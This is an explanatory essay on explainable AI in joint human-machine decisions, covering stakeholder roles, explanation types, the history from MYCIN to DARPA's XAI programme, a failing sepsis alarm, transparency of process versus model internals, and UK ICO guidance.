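# Explainability as a design goal for human-machine decision systems: what it requires and what it does not guarantee

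## Human-machine decisions: the people, the parts and the kinds of explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to help people understand why an AI system produced a particular result. It typically deals with decisions that a person and a machine reach together. A machine-learning model, a program that learns its rule from past cases instead of getting it from a programmer, takes the facts of a case and produces a score, label or recommendation. A person then looks at this output and acts. Doctors work this way with diagnostic models, loan officers with credit scores, and operators with the automated systems they supervise. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, points out that models now often match or beat human experts in accuracy, yet people remain responsible for the outcome. They therefore have an obvious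 reason to want to know how the result was produced.

*Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) adopts a broad definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The question is usually why one result occurred rather than another. Whether an answer is good depends largely on who is asking and which part of the decision puzzles them.

### A biopsy decision and its parts

Suppose a patient's scan shows a small lump that may be cancer. The way to find out is a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue to be examined under a microscope. A biopsy hurts, costs money and carries some risk, but missing a cancer is much worse. The hospital has a model that uses the scan and the patient's record to estimate the probability that the lump is malignant. The screen shows this estimate, called a risk score, beside an explanation of it. The doctor looks at the scan, the score and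 the explanation, and decides whether to do the biopsy.

The decision process is everything between the arrival of this case and the action, and the model is only one part of it. The data include this patient's scan and record, as well as the thousands of older scans from which the model learned. The model's internals are the parameters and computations by which it turns a scan into a score. The display determines what the doctor sees, in what order and with how much detail. The doctor's judgement also draws on things the model never received, such as what the patient mentioned in the consulting room. Hospital rules may require a second opinion above a certain score. Reviewers check how the decision was made, either before the biopsy or long after it.

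Four roles matter in this process, and each brings its own why-question.

| Role | In the biopsy case | The why-question |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The company that builds the model and the staff who fit it into the clinic | Why does the model score scans like these so high, and how can we improve it? |
| Decision-maker | The doctor | Why this score for this patient, and should I act on it? |
| Person affected | The patient | Why do you want to do a biopsy on me (or why not), and can I question that? |
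| Reviewer | A hospital board, a regulator or a professional body | Why did this decision come out as it did, and did everyone do their part properly? |

This scheme condenses a longer one from Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), whose *Interpretable to Whom?* distinguishes six roles: creators, operators who feed the system and receive its output, executors who make the decision, decision-subjects, data-subjects whose personal data trained the model, and examiners. "Decision-maker" here covers both operators and executors, because a doctor using the system fills both roles. The data-subjects are the earlier patients whose scans went into the training set. They may care how their data shape decisions about strangers, and they may not know that the model exists, but its output does not affect whether they have a biopsy.

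Even in a clinic, the roles can be hard to separate. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed about who the executor is when a model advises a doctor. The doctor chooses among treatments and answers for the choice to the professional authorities, but the patient ultimately consents or refuses, or a parent or guardian does so for a child or an incapacitated adult. Hoffman and colleagues had the same difficulty when they interviewed people who work with AI systems. According to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), one of their main findings was that clearly separable groups of stakeholders do not always exist. It is safer to treat the four roles as four sets of questions, since one person may ask questions from any of them.

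The roles can also conflict. In an example from Tomsett and colleagues, a loan applicant wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender worries that an applicant who understands the model too well will game it. An explanation that serves one party may therefore disadvantage another. Differences between roles have also made the vocabulary less clear. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) argue that researchers cannot agree on what "explainable" means because several communities use the word, each with its own purpose in asking "Why?".

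### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because a person can follow its computation directly. Haag gives the example of linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. For the biopsy, this could be a scoring sheet that assigns points for an irregular edge, size and the patient's age, which the doctor could add up by hand. A deep neural network passes the pixels of the scan through many layers of arithmetic that a person cannot follow directly, so someone has to run a separate procedure on the finished model to produce a post-hoc explanation. One simple procedure is to change the input and record what happens to the output, for example by blotting out the edge of the lump, running the model again and seeing how far the score drops. This works on any model because it needs only inputs and outputs. However, a post-hoc explanation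 is separate from the model, so it can be wrong about how the model works.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation concerns one output ("this patient's score is high because of the irregular edge"), whereas a global explanation describes the model's general behaviour ("across all patients, the edge affects the score more than the size does"). A doctor seeing a patient will mostly want a local explanation. A designer looking for a systematic fault needs a global one, as does a doctor deciding whether to use the model at all. Some methods provide both.

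Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the output. In the biopsy case, it might show that the irregular edge raised the score a lot, the patient's age raised it a little, and the lump's small size lowered it. For image data, the shares usually appear as a heat map laid over the scan. In one common family of methods, the shares and the model's average score add up exactly to the score being explained: *f(x)* = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where *f(x)* is this patient's score, φ₀ is the average score, and each remaining φ is the contribution of one input. A large share for the edge describes how the score arose. It doesn't establish that irregular edges have anything to do with cancer, because the attribution would look the same if the model had learned a medically irrelevant pattern.

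A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, for example, "with a smooth edge, this lump would have scored below the level at which the hospital recommends a biopsy." Haag puts these explanations under the question "How to?" because they describe what must differ to get another result. They suit a loan applicant, who may be able to pay off a debt, better than the patient, who cannot smooth the edge of a lump. The doctor can still use the counterfactual to see how close the case was to the threshold and which feature made the difference. Haag groups counterfactuals with anchor explanations, which describe changes that would leave the output as it is, such as "at any age between forty and seventy, this scan would have received the same recommendation."

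Example-based explanations show similar cases and their results, such as five earlier scans that the model scored about as high as the current one, with the biopsy findings for each. They don't list reasons for the score, so the doctor has to compare the scans. This appeals to doctors who have spent years looking at scans, because they can use that experience. But the doctor may settle on a similarity that played no part in the score.

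Finally, a language model can write reasons in ordinary prose: "The lump has an irregular edge and has grown since the last scan; both suggest malignancy, so a biopsy is advisable." The language model may be explaining another model's score, or it may have produced the recommendation itself. Work on this idea, known as rationale generation, predates current chatbots. As Ehsan and Riedl describe it, the work started from the premise that a system can give useful advice about a black box (a model whose workings people cannot see or follow) by learning from its inputs and outputs alone. They compare this to people, who put their thoughts into words without any access to their own neurons. The comparison is also a reason for caution, because people's accounts of their own motives can be unreliable.

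Mistakes in fluent prose are also hard to notice. Ehsan and Riedl report that one of them asked ChatGPT in February 2023 to summarise a paper they had written together. The summary invented the authors' names, which was easy to spot. It also listed three dimensions for their framework, which has two, and the invented one sounded so reasonable that its own author almost missed it. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but a doctor who reads a fluent paragraph about a lump still cannot tell from its fluency whether it reports what produced the score.

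### Where the goal came from

For about fifty years, people have wanted machines that could answer "why". In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, many of them for medicine, which stored a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of this literature, describes an exchange with XPLAIN, an expert system that dealt with the heart drug digitalis. When the program prompted the user for the patient's serum calcium level, the user could type "Why?". The program then displayed its current goal (to begin therapy), the step that goal required (checking for sensitivities) and the particular sensitivity it was checking (the one due to calcium).

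Explanation facilities of this sort grew partly out of programmers' needs. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the facility in MYCIN, a program that advised on infections, began as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in code, and the team then realised that the same rule in English would be useful to a physician. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues justified going further on the grounds that experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept a program's advice if it can explain its actions. Doctors seem to have agreed. In a ranking of fifteen desirable abilities for diagnostic systems, cited in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth.

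An expert system's printout of the rules it had applied was accurate, but it often didn't tell users what they wanted to know. Some rules existed only to make the program run. Others linked a symptom to a disease but left out the cause that connected them. Johanna Moore and William Swartout called this mistake the "recap as explanation" myth, the belief that a summary of a program's inner steps explains its advice. Designers of later systems tried to fit answers to the user's knowledge and goals, and to allow follow-up questions. Then expert systems fell out of favour, and for about two decades work on explanation continued in only a few areas of AI.

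The question of explanation returned with learned models, which are harder to explain than expert systems. People wrote an expert system's rules, but neural networks and other learned models construct their own internal representations, and the most accurate methods often seemed the hardest to explain. In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, presented a programme on this problem to prospective applicants. The slides for that event, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), listed six questions that a user might ask a machine. The first two were "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" The other four asked when the system succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it and how to correct an error. Only the first two call for an explanation in the sense used here. A good record of the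 system's past errors would largely answer the next three.

DARPA's explainable AI programme started in May 2017 and was to last four years. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* defines an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. The intended user was someone who depends on the output, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's alerts to pursue. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The teams used three technical strategies: altering deep networks to learn features that people can recognise or to generate explanations alongside their outputs, developing interpretable models with better performance, and probing an opaque model from outside to infer a simpler approximation of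 it.

Unlike much earlier work, the programme required explanations to be tested on people. The planned experiments compared users who saw explanations with three other groups: users of the same system who saw none, users who saw only partial explanations, and users of a conventional system that could not produce explanations. The comparison within a single system is the most important because it separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of using a different model.

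### Three promises

The first benefit that supporters of explanation promise is better decisions. They expect the doctor who sees why the score is high to do more of the biopsies that find cancer and fewer of those that don't. Gunning made this an explicit test for the DARPA systems, asking whether the explanation improves the user's decision or task performance. Many designers have assumed this benefit, but Haag warns that experiments have given conflicting results.

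Justified trust is a more demanding goal than the acceptance that the builders of expert systems hoped for. An explanation that makes the doctor follow every score has won acceptance, but it does harm whenever the score is wrong. DARPA said that users should "appropriately trust" the system, which also requires them to doubt it when doubt is warranted. Some statements that pass for explanations work against this. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* gives the example of a system that comes with the assurance that the best physicians in the country contributed to it. This may persuade a doctor to adopt the system, but it does not help the doctor spot a bad score.

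Explanations are meant to provide accountability to people who don't use the system themselves. A patient harmed by a needless biopsy, or by a cancer that nobody sampled, may want to know the reason for the decision and challenge it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors may demand explanations, often with rigorous documentation, as evidence that a system meets legal and ethical standards. DARPA's programme did not set out to test whether explanations meet these needs. Its evaluation framework covered the user's satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust, with extra credit for helping the user correct the system's errors, but it had no measure for the patient or the review board.

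## What makes a joint decision process explainable

A decision process can be explainable to one person and not to another. The doctor in the biopsy case may understand well enough why the score is high, while the patient learns only that a computer found something. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an explainable process. As a working definition, a decision process is explainable to a person in a given role, for a given act, if that person can truthfully answer the why-question the act depends on, and can do so in the time available.

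The doctor needs to know why this patient's score is high before deciding whether to take the tissue sample. The patient can then ask the doctor why the sample is needed, and use the answer to decide whether to consent, refuse or seek a second opinion. Tying explanations to specific decisions also helps clarify whom they serve. *Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026) cites the view that explanations have value only relative to a specific purpose, and that talk of general "user needs" can hide that designers or institutions chose those needs.

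The definition sets no requirements for the model's internals, so a process may meet it with an opaque model or fail to meet it with a very simple one. The definition also doesn't require the decision to be good.

### Five conditions, and an alarm that failed most of them

A useful explanation has to come from traceable contributions, make sense to someone in the recipient's role, arrive in time, contain enough detail to act on, and be true. A hospital alarm for sepsis shows what happens when these conditions fail. Sepsis, a disorder of the organs triggered by infection, can kill within hours. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used the Epic Sepsis Module. This part of an electronic record system calculates a risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.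 All six had come to ignore it. A sample of six people recruited through colleagues is too limited to establish how common their complaints are, but the complaints are specific enough to be useful.

**Traceable contributions.** A reviewer has to be able to tell which part of a decision came from the machine and which from the person. Two of the clinicians said that the module commonly issued its alert only after they had diagnosed sepsis, recorded it and started ordering tests and antibiotics. If the record showed the alert and the diagnosis without their times, a reviewer could easily credit the software with the clinician's diagnosis, or blame the wrong party if the diagnosis were wrong. The remedy is a log of what each contributed and when. Herrera and colleagues list such logging among their requirements because they regard many AI harms as failures of joint work, which can occur even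 when the model predicts well.

An explanation needs to be intelligible to people in the role it is meant for. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort the people around a system by their knowledge of the technology and of the field where it is used. Developers typically know a lot about the technology but little about the field, doctors and bankers know the field but little about the technology, and patients and customers know little about either. An explanation written for one group will therefore not suit another. With the sepsis score, even experienced clinicians could not see why an obvious case sometimes scored lower than a less obvious one. One physician said that the score followed none of the diagnostic criteria he knew and had too many parameters to remember.

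Explanations need to arrive in time for the people who use them. An emergency physician estimated that staff who relied strictly on the module would run three to four hours behind their own diagnoses. The model needs vital signs and laboratory results, many of which do not yet exist at the first encounter. An explanation can also come too late because nobody has time to look for it. The module listed how much each factor contributed to the score, but so deep in the interface that only one of the six clinicians knew about it. The same physician estimated that she was interrupted more than twenty times an hour, which leaves little time to search, whereas a review board may have months to get its answer.

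**An explanation needs enough detail for people to act on it.** Most of the clinicians did not know what to do next when the score was high, or when it was low. Ehsan and Riedl call what a person can do with the information in an explanation its actionability. They blame many failures on explanations that tell people things they could have guessed, would struggle to verify or cannot use. Adding more numbers does not solve this, and the clinicians already complained of too many. The right amount of detail depends on the action. "There is a shadow here that we want to look at again" may be enough for a patient to agree to another scan, but a doctor giving a second opinion needs the images.

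**Truth.** The answer has to report what actually produced the decision, including the person's part in it. This is the hardest condition to check, because a false answer can satisfy the other four. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because of her income, when the deciding factor was a recent missed payment. She understands the reason and has time to act on it, but when she finds a better-paid job and applies again, the bank refuses her again because of the missed payment.

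### Explaining the decision without explaining the model

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that high-stakes decisions need explanations, both for good outcomes and for fair procedure. He applies this requirement to the final decision, so an opaque model may contribute if people can explain the decision without appealing to the model. Under this condition, deep neural networks could be used in high-stakes decisions, even though he thinks current methods cannot properly explain them.

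Whether they can do so depends on what the model is used for. Buijsman advises against systems whose output has the same, or nearly the same, content as the decision. If a clinician must decide whether a patient has sepsis and the model outputs a probability of sepsis, the clinician is left to agree or disagree, and an honest explanation will have to mention the number. The biopsy model has this problem, since it gives a probability of cancer to a doctor who is trying to judge whether a lump is cancer. So does a credit score that a loan officer merely confirms. Buijsman treats this as a strong reason to look for another arrangement, but not as a ban. He concedes that if an opaque model still leads to better results, despite the difficulties people have in using it, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it.

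He would allow, for example, a model to suggest which laboratory tests to run in sepsis care, with the clinician then diagnosing from results that clinicians know how to read. In breast screening, a radiologist and a model could examine the same scan separately, and either could flag it for follow-up. A health insurer could use a model to score incoming claims and pay the high-scoring ones automatically, with regular checks. The rest would go to an employee who evaluates them without AI assistance, so that a person can give reasons for every rejected claim.

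No such person answers for the payments. Buijsman accepts this because claimants don't contest approvals, and he thinks the model's reliability is enough justification for them. That may satisfy claimants, but a reviewer who asks why the company paid a fraudulent claim will learn only that the claim scored above the threshold.

### Whether the model swayed the decision anyway

People may leave the model out of their explanation of a joint decision even though it influenced them. Suppose the model recommends measuring lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis. The result is high, the clinician diagnoses sepsis, and her explanation cites the lactate. Her explanation is correct, but it omits the model's influence on what evidence she had. With a different recommendation, she might have reached another diagnosis, or the same one later.

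Buijsman answers that the diagnosis rests on tests the clinician understands. She keeps her skill at interpreting them, although he has to assume that she also keeps her skill at choosing them. His answer works well for the question "Why do you think it is sepsis?", which the decision to start antibiotics depends on, but less well for "Why did you run this test and not that one?" The system in his example displays the five tests that would most reduce its uncertainty. If the test that mattered ranked sixth and nobody ordered it, an explanation of the missed diagnosis that left out the model would be false.

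The example also fits his proposal less well than he suggests. According to Zhang and colleagues, who built the system, SepsisLab, after their interviews, it directly predicts the patient's risk as well as proposing hypotheses and tests. Buijsman describes it as doing only the second. SepsisLab plots the patient's risk of sepsis up to the present and for the next four hours, with an uncertainty band, beside a list that colours patients from green to red by risk. The designers made the score match the one in the existing Epic module so that clinicians would find it familiar. A clinician who cites only the lactate has therefore also seen a prediction with almost the same content as her diagnosis. By Buijsman's criterion, a version that showed only the recommended tests would be safer.

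The screening example has a similar problem. It comes from a Swedish trial of almost 55,000 women, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023). Buijsman writes that a flag from either reader sent the woman to hospital for further tests. But in Radiology Business' account, *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, radiologists first discussed the flagged scans and decided whom to recall. The AI findings informed all of these discussions, according to *AI for mammography screening enter evidence from prospective trials*, a published comment on the trial. The decision to recall was therefore not independent of the model, even if the radiologists' first readings were.

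A follow-up analysis suggests that the source of a flag may have affected whether radiologists acted on it. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. They found cancer in 22% of the recalled women in the first group and 3.4% in the second. Together, these rates give about 1 detected cancer per 100 AI-only flags and 0.5 per 100 flags from a single radiologist. The radiologists may have dismissed the AI's flags too readily, but the AI and the radiologists flagged different scans, and the women who were not recalled had no further tests that could show who was right. The figures therefore don't prove that the source of a flag influenced the radiologists, though they make it hard to assume that it never did.

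A hospital could check this by giving the same case files, without the machine's output, to other clinicians and comparing their decisions with the originals. If the two sets differed no more than clinicians ordinarily differ from one another, explanations that omit the machine would probably be adequate. A larger difference would mean that those explanations leave out a cause. Buijsman reports no such comparison for his examples. His proposal would meet the objection if it let people leave the model out of an explanation only where the model made no difference to what they are explaining. Otherwise they would have to name it, even if they could add only that it ranked a particular test first and that nobody knows why.

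### What other people did with the advice

Even when a model is opaque, colleagues can explain how they have used its advice and what happened. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) proposed adding this information to AI systems and called the approach social transparency. Each past recommendation would carry a record of who did what with it, when and why. Ehsan and Riedl later pointed out that such records work for any model, even one that cannot be inspected at all.

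The idea helps people answer why-questions whose answers lie outside the model. Ehsan and colleagues imagine a seller of cloud software whose AI tool recommends a price and shows the factors behind it. The seller finds the reasoning sound, makes the bid and loses the client. Perhaps the client had a budget problem that wasn't in anyone's data. A colleague who had dealt with the client might have known about it. People in the study called this kind of informal, hard-won understanding "crew knowledge".

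The researchers developed the idea in workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies, then interviewed 29 people who used or built AI systems, mostly in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare. Each interviewee played the seller. The tool recommended a price of 100 dollars and listed its reasons, and the interviewee then named a price and rated their confidence in it. Next, the interviewer showed them records of what earlier sellers had done, including a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer. After reading these records, 26 of the 29 lowered their price, and the average fell from about 111 to 74 dollars. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of ten. Interviewees ranked the "what" and "why" of the records well above the "who" and "when".

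This shows that colleagues' reasons can move people far from a machine's recommendation, but it does not show that the resulting price is better. The scenario had no correct answer, everyone saw the information in the same order, and there was no comparison group. Some people may have been deferring to the director. One interviewee said the director's discount gave sellers permission to do the same.

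The interviewees saw this danger too, and worried about groupthink and following senior people too readily. They also feared that managers would use the records for surveillance. Others asked how anyone would find the relevant comment among hundreds, and why a busy oncologist would bother to write one. A colleague's stated reason can also be wrong, so these records have to meet the truth condition like any other explanation. Their clearest contribution is traceability, because they show where people departed from the machine's advice and what reasons they gave.

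### Four cases

A joint decision process can be explainable even when its model is opaque, if the model only flags cases for a second look. Diagnostic Imaging describes software used in German breast screening with a "safety net" that alerts a radiologist who has read a scan as normal when the software finds something suspicious. If the radiologist looks again, sees a shadow and recalls the woman, he can truthfully tell her that the software prompted him to look again and that he is recalling her because of the shadow. He can't say why the software flagged the scan, but her decision to come back doesn't depend on that, so the process is explainable to both of them for this act. It would not be if he saw nothing on the second look and recalled her anyway, because the unexplained flag would then be the whole reason. Nor is the process explainable to a designer who wants to know why the software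 keeps flagging healthy tissue.

Good results are possible with this kind of arrangement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the German programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it. Slightly fewer women were recalled with AI (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000), though that difference could be due to chance. However, the study was observational, and radiologists chose when to use the software. The software also identifies scans that look normal, so the extra cancers can't all be credited to second looks.

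Suppose a lender's scorecard awards points for income, years in a job and past repayments, and a clerk signs off on every result without reviewing it. The applicant can see where she lost points and what would change the result, so the process is explainable to her for the purpose of applying again. But a form that presents the clerk's signature as an independent judgement misrepresents how the decision was made, even though the scoring model is simple.

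Such signatures are a real risk, and more accurate models may increase it. Buijsman describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate spent less time, clicked less and did worse overall than those whose system was 75% accurate. Once the lender admits that its clerk adds nothing, the process becomes explainable to a reviewer too, though the reviewer may well conclude that the lender should change it.

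An experienced nurse feels that a patient is about to get worse but can't say why. People who would object to an unexplained score often accept such a hunch, but the definition applies equally to humans. As a cybersecurity analyst in the social transparency study said, "People are black boxes too, you know." The nurse's hunch technically meets Buijsman's condition, because nobody has to mention a machine, but it still leaves the decision unexplained.

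A nurse's hunch can justify some actions but not others. A doctor deciding whether to check the patient's blood pressure needs to know only why the nurse called, and "I'm worried about him, and I have usually been right" is a true and sufficient answer. Before operating on someone or refusing them a loan, the decision-maker needs to know what about that person supports the decision. The nurse's track record can show that her feelings deserve attention, but it can't supply that reason. A hunch is best used as Buijsman recommends using an opaque model, to prompt a search for evidence that other people can examine. Pressing the nurse for reasons she doesn't have could lead her to invent some.

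An explanation that a language model writes after someone else has made a decision may not give the actual reasons for it. For example, a caseworker might refuse an application for housing support and ask a language model to write the explanation. The letter could be clear and detailed and cite the right rules. But the model had no part in the refusal and no access to the caseworker's thinking, so at best it has found reasons that would justify the decision. Those reasons could help a reviewer who only wants to know whether the refusal was defensible, but they don't tell the applicant why she was refused. She may spend her appeal disproving a reason that played no part in the decision.

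Asking the caseworker to check the draft is a weak safeguard. Invented details in fluent prose are easy to miss, and a caseworker with forty files may not remember what decided a particular one. The letter can meet the truth condition if she writes down her reasons when she decides, and the language model only rewrites those notes as readable prose. Anyone can then check the letter against the notes.

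## Openness about the process and openness about the model's internals

People use "transparency" for both openness about how a decision was made and openness about how a model works, so an organisation can promise one and deliver the other. Notes that a caseworker writes as she decides can show how she reached her decision, but not how a model works. A published formula shows how a model turns facts into a score, but not who entered the facts, who read the score or whether anyone acted on it.

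A decision process is open to a person if she can find out who and what contributed to the decision, by which steps, on which data and under whose responsibility. A model's internals are open to her if she can obtain the parameters and computations that turned the inputs into the output. Both definitions concern access. She may still not understand what she obtains, and a lot of argument about transparency comes from treating access and understanding as the same thing.

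A system can be open about its process without being open about its model's internals, and vice versa. A hospital could replace its biopsy model with one from another supplier whose internals are hidden, and still keep equally good records of who saw which score and when. A bank could publish its scoring formula but keep no record of who entered an applicant's income. There are real systems with both kinds of openness, with only one, and with neither.

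| | Internals open | Internals closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Process open** | The Public Safety Assessment in New Jersey's courts: published points, published recommendations, reasons from judges who depart from them | The Swedish breast-screening trial: a published account of who read each scan and how recalls came about, with a commercial neural network |
| **Process closed** | Meta's Llama 3.1: anyone can download the weights, but Meta has not published the training documents | The Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefit: no reasons for officials or for parents |

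New Jersey's judges use the Public Safety Assessment when deciding whether to release someone before trial. It adds up points for nine facts, such as the person's age at arrest and earlier failures to appear in court, and a defence lawyer can redo the sum on paper. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a self-learning model in the Netherlands picked out benefit applications for manual review, but the officials who reviewed them received no information about why the score was high, so they could hardly have explained it to the parents.

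Most systems are partly open, and often to some people only. A regulator may inspect what an applicant will never see.

### What stands between a person and a model

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. A company or state may keep the workings secret. People who can see them may lack the technical literacy to understand them. The third source is the character of machine learning itself and the scale at which organisations use it. A model tuned over a huge number of variables doesn't work in steps that suit human reasoning, however skilled the reader.

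Publication ends secrecy, and training, or an expert who acts for the person affected, can deal with illiteracy. Neither helps with scale, so a campaign to make a company "open the black box" can succeed completely without making the system any easier to understand.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) explains that understanding an open model could mean understanding the whole model, its parts, or the algorithm that trained it.

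He calls a model simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. The scoring sheet for the biopsy easily meets this definition. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that even a model made of simple rules can have too many for a person to work out the result in her head. A compact neural network can be easier to simulate than a linear model with ten thousand inputs.

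A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A model with obscure inputs doesn't qualify, for instance when engineers have combined several measurements into one artificial variable. Even a simple weight can be misleading. In Lipton's example, a model predicts the risk of flu from facts that include vaccination. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or infancy, because people in those groups are both more vulnerable to flu and more likely to get the vaccine.

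Lipton reserves "algorithmic transparency" for the training algorithm. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single best solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks. The later *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* applies the term to the procedure that generates an output, and so does *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which otherwise follows Lipton's scheme closely. The change matters because a person can understand how a model was trained without understanding what it learned. Under Lipton's definition, a model can also be simulatable without being algorithmically transparent. A lender's ten-line scorecard, for example, is simulatable even if the lender conceals how it arrived at the points. The newer usage makes the three senses of transparency look like successive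 levels, with simulatability the highest.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) focuses on opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access to the system, rather than opacity caused by secrecy or technical illiteracy. Her example is physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, who want to know what their software discards when it keeps only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. She distinguishes between knowing the algorithm, knowing the code that implements it and knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion.

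Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, or the high-level rules that take it from input to output. Programmers can lose this knowledge even when they wrote all the code themselves. For example, climate modellers gradually add new components for clouds, sea ice or vegetation, and connect them with fixes that have no theoretical motive and serve only to make the program work. After enough of these fixes, the program may no longer follow the algorithm described in its documentation.

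Structural transparency means knowing how the code implements the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, computed the same function with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors. Researchers in the field relied on both packages and knew the intended algorithm, but they had not noticed the errors.

Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, with the actual hardware and data. When cosmic rays flip bits in the circuits of balloon-borne telescopes, the telescopes record corrupted data, and studying the algorithm or the code will not reveal the corruption. Creel's other example is scores that predict reoffending. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a score that counts earlier arrests will reflect that difference. The fault is not visible in the formula, so finding it requires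 asking how the data were produced. That question is about the process, in the sense used here, so run transparency overlaps with both kinds of openness.

Creel argues that a system can have any one of her three kinds of transparency without the others. She also objects to Lipton's simulatability, or at least to one reading of it, because following one input through to one output doesn't make the whole model transparent. Otherwise a bewildering program would count as transparent whenever someone traced the case in which it immediately returns an error message. In a joint decision, though, the doctor may need only the path that produced this patient's score, whereas a designer who wants to predict the next fault needs to understand the rest of the model.

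In her account of neural networks, someone with the weights and the input can trace every neuron's response and predict the classification, at least in a smaller network. That person still won't know the algorithm, why the network succeeded, or how much each neuron contributed.

### The UK guidance divides explanations differently

*Explaining decisions made with AI* is joint guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Its central distinction is different from the one between process and internals, although the two sound similar.

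The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, a chapter of that guidance, describes process-based explanations as demonstrating good governance throughout a system's design and use. Outcome-based explanations tell people what happened in a particular decision. If a bank refused someone a loan, a process-based explanation would cover where the training data came from, how the bank tested for bias and who was accountable at each stage. An outcome-based explanation would cover which data about the applicant the bank used, how the model turned them into a result and how the loan officer interpreted that result.

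The guidance applies this division to six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Rationale shows the difficulty best. Under the outcome heading, organisations should explain how the model's variables and rules transform inputs into outputs, which concerns internals. Under the same heading, the ICO also asks them to explain how and why any person who had a meaningful part in the decision reached their judgement, which concerns process. Naming the input data used in the case also counts as outcome-based.

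The guidance's distinction is therefore different from the one between process and internals. In the ICO's vocabulary, "process-based" means roughly "about the system in general", and "outcome-based" means "about this case". Either kind of explanation can cover process or internals. The bank's rules for reviewing refusals are general facts about the process, and the officer's override last Tuesday is a particular one. The weight on missed payments is a general fact about the internals, and the eleven points this applicant lost because of it are particular to her case. A bank could publish excellent process-based explanations without telling an applicant how it processed her own application.

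The ICO and Turing guidance sets out good practice and is not a statutory code, as the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* states. It dates from May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance*). In December 2025 it carried a notice that it was under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. By July 2026 the notice said only that the Act's data protection provisions were in force. The guidance still stands, although the law has changed since it appeared, and the ICO's list of guidance in development, *Technology*, did not include a revision.

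Newer documents may supersede it. In March 2026 the ICO (2026) opened a consultation on separate draft guidance about automated decision-making, and it lists the final version for winter 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account, but lawyers don't expect it to take effect before 2027.

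### MYCIN had all its rules and few of the reasons

MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections, was more open about its internals than almost any later system. It could display the rule it was currently applying and, when a physician typed HOW, the rules behind a conclusion. A physician with enough patience could have checked a whole consultation this way.

When William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, he found that they lacked the reasons behind them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The trace contains the child's age, the rule and the conclusion, but not the fact that the drug settles in growing bones and teeth and can discolour the teeth for life. A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule, for example when an infection may kill the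 child and no other drug will work, but a student who has only the rule can't tell that the harm it prevents is cosmetic rather than fatal.

Another of Clancey's examples is a rule that treats alcoholism as evidence for certain bacteria. The rule checks that the patient is over seventeen before MYCIN asks about drinking. Age has no bearing on the bacteria, but a programmer added the check so that MYCIN wouldn't ask whether a child was an alcoholic. The trace lists the two conditions together, and they look equally medical.

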